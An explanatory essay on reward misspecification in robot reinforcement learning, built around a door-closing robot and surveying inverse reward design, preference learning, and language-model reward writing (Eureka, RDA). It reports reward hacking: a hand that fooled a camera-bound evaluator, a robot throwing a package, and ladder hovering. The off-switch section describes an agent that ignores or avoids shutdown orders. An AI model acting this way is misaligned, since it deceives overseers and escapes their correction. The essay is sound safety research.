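Their example is abstract, but it fits a robot that has to shut a door whenever someone opens it. The robot waits 100 steps on average for the door to open, and waiting earns nothing. It then spends one step grasping the handle, which loses it 1 point for effort, and one step shutting the door, which earns 100. Over the 102-step cycle it earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

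Suppose the designer gives the robot 5 points for each step at the handle instead of subtracting 1. A robot that keeps shutting the door earns 105 points per cycle, or about 1.03 per step. A robot that takes the handle and never lets go earns 5 per step. Under the original reward, never letting go earns −1 per step, which is the worst any policy can do.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this mistake dangerous: the robot can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily stay in or return to states with high value but little reward. The first condition doesn't hold in Door Close because the robot keeps earning points after the door shuts. It would hold if the episode ended when the door shut, which is why hovering beat shutting the door in the earlier calculation for that case.

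Using a state's value as the potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and Ng and colleagues recommend it. The robot then earns points for moving to a more valuable state and loses them if it goes back. If it earns those points again at every step it stays there, the best behaviour can change.

The two conditions also occur in Atari games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues trained agents on these games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. But it can stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and the trained agent did, because the learned reward function kept rewarding it for being in a position that usually leads to the key.

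In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It received learned reward for this but no points in the game. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed, which suggests that the learned reward function also rewarded nearly catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues regard that as a separate error. They also caution that their proof covers only the three-state example, and that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. The games show the same pattern, but not how often it occurs in robot tasks.

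## Treat the written reward as evidence of what is wanted

Ordinary training maximizes the written reward in every situation, including those the designer never thought about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. People interpret each other in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

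### Gold, dirt and lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava. When lava lies between the robot and the gold, the robot drives straight into it.

Alice's tests contained no lava, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the results. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence of whether she minds lava. The method, called inverse reward design, expresses this reasoning as a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce the behaviour they want in the training environment, but assumes nothing about how those rewards work elsewhere.

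The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w a guess at the weights she really wants. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals when the robot optimises w̃ in the training environment. The probability that Alice would write w̃ if she wanted w is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The product w·φ̃ measures how good the training behaviour is if w is what Alice wants. The number β sets how reliable a designer she is. At 0 she picks a reward at random, and at a high value she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess:

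P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is how likely the guess was beforehand. The written weights enter only through the behaviour they produce in training, so two guesses that value all possible training behaviour equally keep the same relative odds.

### Illustration: a glass door

Suppose every training door was light and a slam did it no damage. The written reward gives 1 point for a shut door. The robot then meets a door made of glass, and considers three guesses about what its designer wants:

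- **Shut at any cost:** 1 point for a shut door, and nothing for a blow to glass.
- **Shut with care:** 1 point for a shut door, and −10 for a blow to glass.
- **Open:** −1 point for a shut door, and nothing for a blow to glass.

Assume that β is 5, that the guesses start out equally likely, and that the only other reward the designer could have written was one for leaving doors open. The formula gives "shut at any cost" and "shut with care" 49.8 per cent each, and "open" 0.3 per cent. Training has shown that the designer wants doors shut, but it has provided no evidence about glass, and it would provide none about a person standing behind the door.

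To choose the robot's plan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of guesses according to their probabilities and pick the plan whose worst score in that sample is highest. Maximising the average reward over all the guesses would ignore how much they disagree. The table shows why the scores need a common reference point.

| Action at the glass door | Shut at any cost | Shut with care | Open | Worst score, compared with doing nothing | Worst score, compared with training |
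|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slam it | 1 | −9 | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| Close it gently | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Either way, the robot doesn't slam the door. But if it compares each plan with doing nothing, it leaves the door open because of a guess with a probability of 0.3 per cent. That guess has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 97 per cent chance in a sample of 1,000, so a larger sample would make the robot less useful. If it compares each plan with what it did in training, it closes the door gently. This comparison also worked best in the paper's tests, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

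Inverse reward design wouldn't correct the original slam. It assumes that the behaviour in training was roughly what the designer wanted, and in training the robot slammed light doors. If the designer could have written a penalty for force and didn't, the omission counts as evidence that slamming light doors is acceptable. The method can make a robot careful in new situations, but its inference is wrong if the designer didn't want the slam and failed to notice or prevent it.

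### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two versions, the robot's features already identified the terrain. One version added lava, with a weight that training had never tested. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The robot that used inverse reward design couldn't tell which sensor its designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target on which both agreed. In both versions, it avoided lava much more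 reliably than the literal robot.

The harder versions had no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers that depended on its terrain, and the intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, the robot still mostly avoided lava, because many formulas that fitted the training maps equally well gave lava a low score. When they used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and rewarded the label, both robots did worse. The classifier had to give lava one of these familiar labels, which hid that the square was unusual.

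These experiments show that the calculation can work, but the worlds were tiny and no person designed the rewards. In the two easier versions, the program picked the written reward at random.

### One reward for each environment

The same formula can also make rewards easier to write. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often finds that fixing the behaviour in one spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each. Averaging the weights wouldn't work, since the weight on a vase means nothing in a room without one. Their method asks instead which common reward would approve of the behaviour that each written reward produces in its own environment:

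P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × P(w̃₂ | w) × …

The researchers tested this with people recruited online. Thirty participants used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, and 60 did the same for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Each participant tried both methods. The screen showed the movement that a hidden "true" reward would produce, and participants tried to set rewards that reproduced it. The researchers measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses in new environments by following the inferred reward.

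On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants' ease ratings were also 84.6 per cent higher. The grid study also tested inverse reward design on formulas that people had written. Treating a single reward for all five maps as evidence, instead of taking it literally, reduced regret, though separate rewards reduced it further.

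Follow-up studies on grid maps found smaller gains, with time falling by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy anyway, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The method saved significant time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

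A designer could use the method to write separate rewards for a light door, a glass door and a door with someone behind it, but somebody would still have to think of each case. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the average of the inferred rewards, so their robot isn't especially cautious about anything the designer forgot. Because participants copied a movement they could see, the studies don't show how well the method works for people who have to decide for themselves what they want.

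### Asking instead of avoiding

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a program that buys flights. The customer would pay $3 more to avoid flying overnight, but the written reward covers only price and stopovers. The program picks the right flight in the test, so the customer never notices the omission. Inverse reward design correctly leaves open whether the customer minds overnight flights, but that doesn't help the program choose a flight. Their method asks the customer to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it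 to buy an $8 daytime flight, and learns from the answer. In tests with simulated customers, it did better in new situations than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

Questions can also take the form of new environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, wrote a program that searches for driving situations in which a revised reward would be most informative. Fourteen robotics experts used it to design rewards for a simulated car. The resulting cars broke fewer rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road, than when the program picked situations at random or by how crowded the road was. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A similar program could present a designer with a glass door if the simulator included one.

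Recent robot projects use related ideas, but start from demonstrations or comparisons of behaviour instead of a written reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, such as a mug's distance from a laptop. The person giving the demonstrations may not care about that distance, or may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to control it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

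Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved its learned reward by about 2 per cent of the available range. When it only asked for more demonstrations, or showed what it had learned before asking, the reward got slightly worse. The explanation always named the right feature in this study, so the result shows that people can use a correct explanation but doesn't show that the robot will always find one.

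*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested a method of this kind in a kitchen with a cat, a stove and a knife. After ten questions, the method chose movements that kept a real Franka arm away from the cat and the stove, with the knife pointing away from the cat. It learned only beforehand, from movements generated in a simulator.

### Missing features and costly calculations

The robot can be uncertain only about rewards that its features can express. If the door robot measures the door's angle and the position of its hand, but not what the door is made of, "shut no matter what" and "shut with care" become the same reward. The robot then slams the glass door with no uncertainty about the reward. A badly chosen feature can do similar damage. In the kitchen test, the program measured distance from the centre of the stove, so the hand could pass close to the edge and still appear well clear.

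Language models may help supply missing distinctions. *GIFT* (2026) uses one to infer the purpose behind demonstrations on a Franka arm. From examples of packing, the model inferred that the person wanted to pack art supplies, and applied this to modelling clay, which hadn't appeared in the demonstrations. The robot then depends on the language model correctly inferring what matters.

Inference also takes a lot of computation. To calculate Z(w), the program must work out what the robot would do under every reward the designer could have written. If training one policy takes a day, 1,000 possible rewards take 1,000 days on the same machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a limited sample of rewards, or treat the behaviour in training as if it were a set of demonstrations. Even so, He and Dragan say that running ordinary reinforcement learning inside the calculation is intractable, and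 their tests use a fast planner with a known model of how the car moves. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for robots that learn contact-heavy tasks by trial and error.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the worst case but doesn't try to infer the designer's intentions. It trains a policy to do well under the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the written one. This policy earned higher and steadier true rewards than an earlier method over a wide range of correlations. But the designer has to choose the correlation to assume, and a cautious choice can again make the robot too timid.

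A more basic objection is that the designer may misunderstand the environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who rewards a robot for pressing one of two switches, believing that it leads to a safe state, when the other switch does. No reward for pressing a switch can both look right to the supervisor and produce the right result, so there is no single "true" reward to infer. A designer who thinks every door has a damper might make the same kind of mistake by rewarding hard pushes.

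In their tests on five kinds of grid world, a version of inverse reward design broke an average of 0.9 to 6 of the user's expectations, depending on the map. Their own method, which asks the user which squares to visit or avoid, broke none. But their version of inverse reward design left out the calculation of probabilities, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the original. Their own method also has to be given the user's false beliefs about the environment in advance.

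### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

A robot that is unsure of its reward also has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the robot from the illustration thinks slamming the glass door is equally likely to be worth 1 point or −9. Slamming it is worth −4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is correct and stops only a harmful slam, letting the person decide is worth 0.5 on average, so that is the robot's best choice.

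The robot's incentive to wait for the person's decision weakens as the robot becomes more certain and the person less reliable. If the chance of harm is only 1 per cent and the person makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting 0.88, so the robot scores higher by ignoring the person even though it is still slightly uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but does not prove that uncertainty is enough.

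Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown order. In one example, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of containing a reward formula with the wrong sign. The faulty machine is still uncertain about what the person wants, but its formula gives a higher reward for carrying on in every case, so it ignores the order. Doing so is harmful 5 per cent of the time and loses 50 points. The average loss is therefore 2.5 points, which is more than the maximum of 2 that the machine could earn.

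Carey argues for a stop mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked part of the program, rather than on the whole reward calculation being correct. In the example, forcing the machine to obey the shutdown order makes the average result positive again. But the faulty version avoids the place where it would receive the order, if it can.

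## Let people or language models supply the reward

People can help train a robot as well as press its stop button in an emergency. They watch it practise and repeatedly choose the better of two attempts, and a neural network learns a reward from their choices. Alternatively, a language model reads a description of the task and writes the reward formula. Neither approach requires an engineer to list in advance everything that matters.

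### How comparisons become a reward

The person sees two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A reward model scores every step of each clip and adds up the scores. To turn the two totals into a predicted choice, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

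P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the totals for the two clips. If they are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50 per cent chance.

Suppose clip A shows the arm slamming the door, clip B shows it closing the door by the handle, and a barely trained reward model gives them totals of 2 and 1. The formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person will prefer A, but the person picks B. The training program calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice, −log(0.27) = 1.31, and adjusts the network to reduce it. If the new totals are 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, the predicted chance of the person picking B rises from 27 to 65 per cent and the error falls to 0.44.

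While the robot practises, the program periodically picks pairs of clips from the robot's stored attempts, collects the person's answers and refits the reward model. It then recalculates the reward for every stored step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm continues training with the new rewards.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. The answers therefore can't determine whether an ordinary step should score slightly above or slightly below zero. This doesn't matter if all episodes last equally long, but if episodes end when the door shuts, a small positive score per step could give the robot a higher total for leaving the door open.

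### A slam that nobody foresaw

The best argument for learning from comparisons is that a person comparing clips only has to recognise the slam, whereas an engineer has to think of it before writing a penalty. If the robot finds a new trick halfway through training, clips of it can appear in the next round of comparisons. Inverse reward design, however, would not have corrected the original slam.

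People can also judge movements that are hard to describe in a formula. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

But the person can only rank what the robot does. If the robot has never used the handle, both clips show slams, and the person can at most favour the gentler one. The penalty the model learns may also be too small, because clips are much shorter than episodes.

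Suppose the model has learned to give 0.2 points for every step with the door shut and nothing otherwise. One 25-step clip shows a slam that leaves the door shut for the last 10 steps, so it scores 2 points. In the other, the hand guides the door carefully but hasn't finished closing it, so it scores 0. The person prefers the careful clip. To predict that preference with 99 per cent confidence, the model has to subtract about 6.6 points for the slam, which brings that clip's total to −4.6. After that, the program has almost no error left to correct.

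But over a full episode, slamming the door at step 20 instead of closing it carefully at step 80 keeps it shut for 60 more steps, which adds 12 points without discounting. Overall, the slam earns 5.4 points more than the careful close, even though the model ranks the clips as the person does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slam's lead shrinks to about 2 points. Comparing whole episodes would reveal the conflict, but the person would have to watch far more footage.

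### The grasp that only looked like one

Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from evaluators who watched from a single camera angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

More answers would not have solved this problem. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but everyone who watched from that angle would be likely to make the same mistake, and each such answer made the false grasp more rewarding. The added lines worked, but somebody had to notice the trick first. Video of a door has similar blind spots, since a silent clip filmed from the front may show little about how hard the door hits the frame.

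### What the answers cost

According to Cao and colleagues, the usual set-up on Meta-World uses 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. The user in Hejna and Sadigh's door test answered up to 400 in about an hour, across four training runs. At that pace, answering 5,000 for a single task would take more than 12 hours.

Cao and colleagues reduce the number by starting from a rough reward and learning only a correction:

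reward = rough reward + learned correction

The rough reward can be a simple formula based on distances, a formula written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. The correction is limited to between −1 and 1 per step. On pressing a button and unlocking a door, robots trained on the rough reward alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, while those trained with the correction reached 100 per cent. They still reached 100 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward, so the comparisons can correct even a formula that is completely wrong.

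In these tests, a program answered the questions using a hidden hand-written reward. The results therefore show how well the method recovers an existing formula, not whether it captures something the formula left out.

Real people also make mistakes. The researchers imitated this on the button task by having the program sometimes give the wrong answer. The table shows the final success rates in per cent.

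| Source of the reward | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Distance formula plus correction | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 formula plus correction | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Reward from demonstrations plus correction | 46.5 | 28.8 |

With correct answers, robots trained directly on the hidden reward learned the task perfectly, so an error rate of one in ten caused most of the drop in performance when robots learned from comparisons alone. Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained reward model tolerated wrong answers up to about a quarter of the time, but on a different task. The safe error rate evidently depends on the method and the task. People are more likely to make errors when clips look alike, especially if they have to choose one.

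Five volunteers tested the method on a window-opening task, making 400 comparisons in total. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons alone. However, the screen showed each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide, so the volunteers' answers weren't entirely independent of a formula.

A choice alone also doesn't show what the person objected to. In a slam, the arm moves fast, the gripper may be closed and the hand may be far from the handle, and any of these could be why the person rejected it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds an optional reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", and converts it into numbers that the reward model can learn from.

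### Reward models that judge video

Such comparisons usually train a reward for one task. Many researchers now want a single model that can score any task using camera images and a written instruction. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) classifies 114 methods for judging robots, many of which build on large pre-trained models.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the hand-written rewards of 24 simulated tasks, including Door Close. Most of the tasks come from Meta-World. The network receives two camera images and a description of the goal. Its training also uses pairs and a formula equivalent to Bradley-Terry, but each item in a pair is a single moment instead of a clip, and the hand-written reward determines which is better.

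On new attempts at familiar tasks, the model ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs of images correctly when their hand-written rewards differed by 6 to 70 per cent of the full range. It did worse on larger differences, because images that look nearly the same can have very different rewards. For example, it can't tell exactly when an object slips out of the gripper.

Krack and colleagues left one task, closing a drawer, out of the training. The model ranked only 51 per cent of pairs correctly on that task, close to chance, compared with 93 per cent on tasks it had trained on. They attribute this largely to the hand-written reward for closing a drawer, which is nearly all-or-nothing, while their model gives gradual scores. The model ranked pairs much more accurately when the attempts came from an expert policy.

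In one of these attempts, the expert moved away from the drawer before closing it. The model's score fell as the expert moved away, as it should when the reward is for approaching the drawer. Many other video models are trained to treat later frames of a demonstration as showing more progress than earlier ones. A model trained this way on that attempt would reward the robot for moving away from the drawer.

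Krack and colleagues used the new model to train robots on eight of the tasks the model had been trained on. They rewarded the robot for success and added the model's score as a potential-based bonus. Robots learned most of the tasks with this bonus or with the hand-written reward, but not with the success reward alone. They did not learn assembly with any of the three.

This wouldn't stop a robot from slamming the door. A perfect copy of the Door Close reward has the same gaps as the original, and a potential-based bonus can't change which behaviour is best, at least when the images show everything relevant. The model also evaluates one moment at a time, so it can't detect how fast the door is moving.

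The reward model in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* comes closer to including the handle in the reward. It matches several recent frames to the written stage description that fits them best, then scores progress within that stage. The first Door Close description mentions grabbing the handle, but the code that labels the training demonstrations doesn't check whether the robot has grasped it.

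In one test, the model learned from demonstrations of opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer, and then supplied the reward for closing a door. Robots did about as well with it as with a version trained on door closing. The success rate doesn't show whether the robots used the handle.

The paper also measures how far its learned rewards are from hand-written ones, after removing differences that can't affect the best policy. On a door-opening task, the distance was 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.52. Three earlier methods had lower correlations, between zero and about 0.36. On a real furniture assembly task, the learned reward had a correlation of about 0.99 with people's labels for the stages. After 150 practice episodes on that task, a robot completed 2.45 stages on average, up from 1.10.

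A model trained only on expert attempts may misjudge a beginner's clumsy ones. The method therefore trains a robot on the first version of the reward, then retrains the model on the robot's flawed attempts. RoboReward (2026), a dataset and a family of reward models for real robots, addresses the shortage of failures differently. As Krack and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model writes new instructions for existing videos, so that a success at one task becomes a failure or a partial success at another. A video of a door closing could become a failed attempt to open it. This teaches the reward model to tell outcomes apart, but it would learn to tell a slam from a careful close only if some instructions specified how to close the door.

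Near misses are another difficulty. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose scoring an attempt by how closely its final image resembles the end of a successful demonstration. They plan to test the score on attempts that leave the object beside a container or still in the gripper above it, which can look like successes from one camera. They also suggest taking the lowest score over the last few frames. For a door, this would withhold the reward if the door bounced open again during those frames, but it would not penalize a hard slam if the door stayed shut.

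### Eureka: write, train, select, revise

Language models can write the formula itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did this with GPT-4 in a repeated loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy on each one that runs and scores the policy with the benchmark's own measure of success.
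3. The program keeps the best reward and records how each of its terms changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this record and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search lasted five rounds and trained up to 80 policies. The researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 policies.

Eureka generated rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot, and they beat those written by the benchmarks' expert designers on 83 per cent of the tasks. With Eureka's reward and training in two stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen, which nobody had achieved with a hand-written reward. When GPT-4 received only the success scores, without the record of the individual reward terms, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

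Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better than the experts' did. When GPT-4 started from an expert's formula, it produced a better reward than either the expert's or the one it wrote from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which measurements matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

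Eureka's loop selects rewards by success and doesn't check for slams. If one reward trained a robot to slam the door every time and another trained it to use the handle but fail occasionally, Eureka would keep the first. Meta-World's designers also judged their revisions by success rate.

Ma and colleagues recognised that a success measure may not match what people want. In a variant of their method, Eureka, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote what it should do differently, and GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the reward. The robot then ran slightly slower but more steadily. Twenty people who hadn't taken part compared videos of it and the original Eureka robot, and a large majority preferred the new one.

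### A language model that watches the robot

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to watch the robot. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into stages and write rewards for them. After each round of training, GPT-5 receives images of the robot's attempts and the value of each reward term. It scores each stage as a failure, a partial success or a success, and explains why. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average stage score and revises it, whereas Eureka selects by the benchmark's success measure.

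The researchers compared the two systems on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots. Eureka also used GPT-5 and had the same computing budget. The table shows how well the robots followed the instructions, which the researchers call alignment, and how often the robots succeeded, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward written by | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
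|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (dense reward) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both systems beat the human-written rewards on success. On the longer HumanoidBench tasks, however, Eureka's robots often succeeded in the wrong way. One instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark counted the throw as a success, just as Meta-World counts a slammed door as one.

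Early in the search, RDA's robot also took a shortcut, leaning its torso against the package. Its success rate was 1.0, but its alignment score was only 0.30. GPT-5 detected the weak contact between hands and package, and changed the code to reward pushing only while both hands were touching. The code now multiplies the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward, whereas multiplying by the average would give it half. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

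A similar change would work for the door. If the robot were rewarded for progress in closing it only while the hand held the handle, a slam would lose most of its reward. The instruction might not have to mention the handle, because RDA also prompts GPT-5 to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour. GPT-5 has been trained on a lot of text about doors, so it might identify a slam as unintended without being told to.

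The alignment scores are weaker evidence than the success rates because no person assigned them. GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company as GPT-5, rated how well five videos of each policy matched the instruction. RDA selects rewards using a similar judgement and Eureka doesn't, so the comparison favours RDA. If both models failed to detect the same fault, such as a false grasp seen from one angle, RDA could preserve it and still score well.

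Analyzing images of the robot seems to make the difference. On two of the tasks, inserting a charger and delivering the package, the researchers added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time. Continuing from earlier policies raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the image analysis raised alignment to 0.82 and average success from 0.55 to 0.83.

RDA still has trouble when one stage interferes with the next. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

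### Rewards from people's own words

*ROSETTA* (2026), by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, lets people watch the robot, then use ordinary language to ask for changes. A language model first makes the request specific. For example, it turned a request to put light things in one bin and dark things in the other into a list of which fruit and balls belonged in each. The model then plans the stages, writes the reward code and checks it for errors before the robot trains again. Over 116 requests, the average success rate was 87 per cent, and people were satisfied with 86 per cent of the results.

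The two measures diverge when the requests are split by length. The satisfaction score in the last row runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 80 | 36 |
| Average success rate | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Requests with a satisfied person | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 76.4 | 92.4 |

Robots learned the short tasks more reliably, but people were happier with the long ones. In one long task, the robot had to push two cubes together and put a third on top. It succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, yet the person gave the result the full 100 points. Ease of training and satisfaction are related, but a reward that is easy to learn from may not match what the person asked for. The language model writes the reward and also the code that evaluates the robot's progress, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

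Mistakes can also pass from one reward to the next. In one case, the model wrongly set the gripper's target 10 centimetres above an apple. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The model copied the error into the next reward, and this time the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering the gripper far enough. Its success rate and satisfaction score were both zero.

### Less labour, but still a proxy

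Eureka and RDA save a lot of labour. The cabinet-door reward that Mu and colleagues examined took its developers more than a month, while they need a description, access to the simulator's code and computing time. RDA trains 20 policies for each ManiSkill task and 40 for each HumanoidBench task, and its results were worse when it tried fewer rewards per round.

Robots can still exploit reward formulas written by language models. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated pair of hands that had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the robot collected it by holding them slightly open without completing the task. An engineer could have made the same mistake, since a reward for open scissors sounds exactly like the goal.

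Their remedy is to work out from earlier training runs which reward terms lead to success, and to have the language model leave out the others. The model can then write a usable reward for a new task on the first attempt. But the method judges terms by their effect on the task score, so if a slam counts as success, that score gives no evidence against a term that encourages slamming.

A request in plain language can fail in a similar way. When someone asked ROSETTA's robot to pause 2 centimetres above a ball and then continue down, the most successful policies paused and stayed there. The reward couldn't express the request because it didn't track whether the robot had already paused, and the researchers asked people to avoid such requests. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, explains more generally that code can measure exactly what it was written to measure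 and still miss the intended behaviour, because the simulator's variables leave out part of the task. For instance, if the code can't access contact force, a language model can't directly penalise a hard blow, however clearly someone asks for a gentle close.

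## Is a slammed door a failure?

A reward can favour a gentle close only if somebody decides that gentleness is part of the task. Hejna and Sadigh treated the slam as a solution, but someone who lives with the door might call the same movement a fault. They would disagree about whether "close the door" covers how the robot closes it.

### The case for judging by the outcome

Meta-World counts a slammed door as a success because the door ends up shut. It even tries to keep its rewards "minimally opinionated" about how the robot moves. Handles suit human hands, so a robot with a two-fingered gripper may do better without using the handle.

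Rules about how a robot should do a task can also make the result worse. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) gives the example of a reward that encourages a robot to walk like a person when a faster gait exists. Designers add such heuristic rewards, as the paper calls them, to the task reward, which measures the result. If a heuristic reward has too much weight, the robot collects that reward and neglects the task.

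Their method, HEPO, sets a minimum standard for the result:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the return from the task reward, and H is the return from the guidance. π is the main policy, and π_H is a second policy that learns from the guidance alone. The program trains both at once, and each learns from the other's attempts as well as its own. To enforce the minimum, the program multiplies the task reward by 1 + α. When π does worse at the task than π_H, α rises and gives the task reward more weight; when π does better, α falls, though never below zero.

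The researchers tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, including walking and two-handed manipulation, with five training runs per task. The table shows task scores averaged over the middle half of all runs. A score of 0 matches random movement, and 1 matches the average result from the benchmark's own guidance.

| Reward used in training | Task score |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus guidance in potential-based form | 0.02 |
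| Task reward plus guidance, fixed weight | 0.84 |
| Guidance alone | 0.98 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating guidance alone. So the guidance limited the robots somewhat, but without it they learned far less. The potential-based form of guidance, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, did not help within the training time available.

In a second test, twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a guidance formula for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO did better than training on the guidance alone with nine of the twelve formulas, and neither method learned anything from the other three. Two of those three had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

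These scores measure only the result, so they can't be used to decide whether it also matters how the robot achieves it. Lee, Hong and Agrawal consider a robot that walks slowly in a human style to be exploiting the guidance, but someone who wanted the human style would say that a robot with a fast, strange gait is exploiting the task reward.

### What a hard impact does

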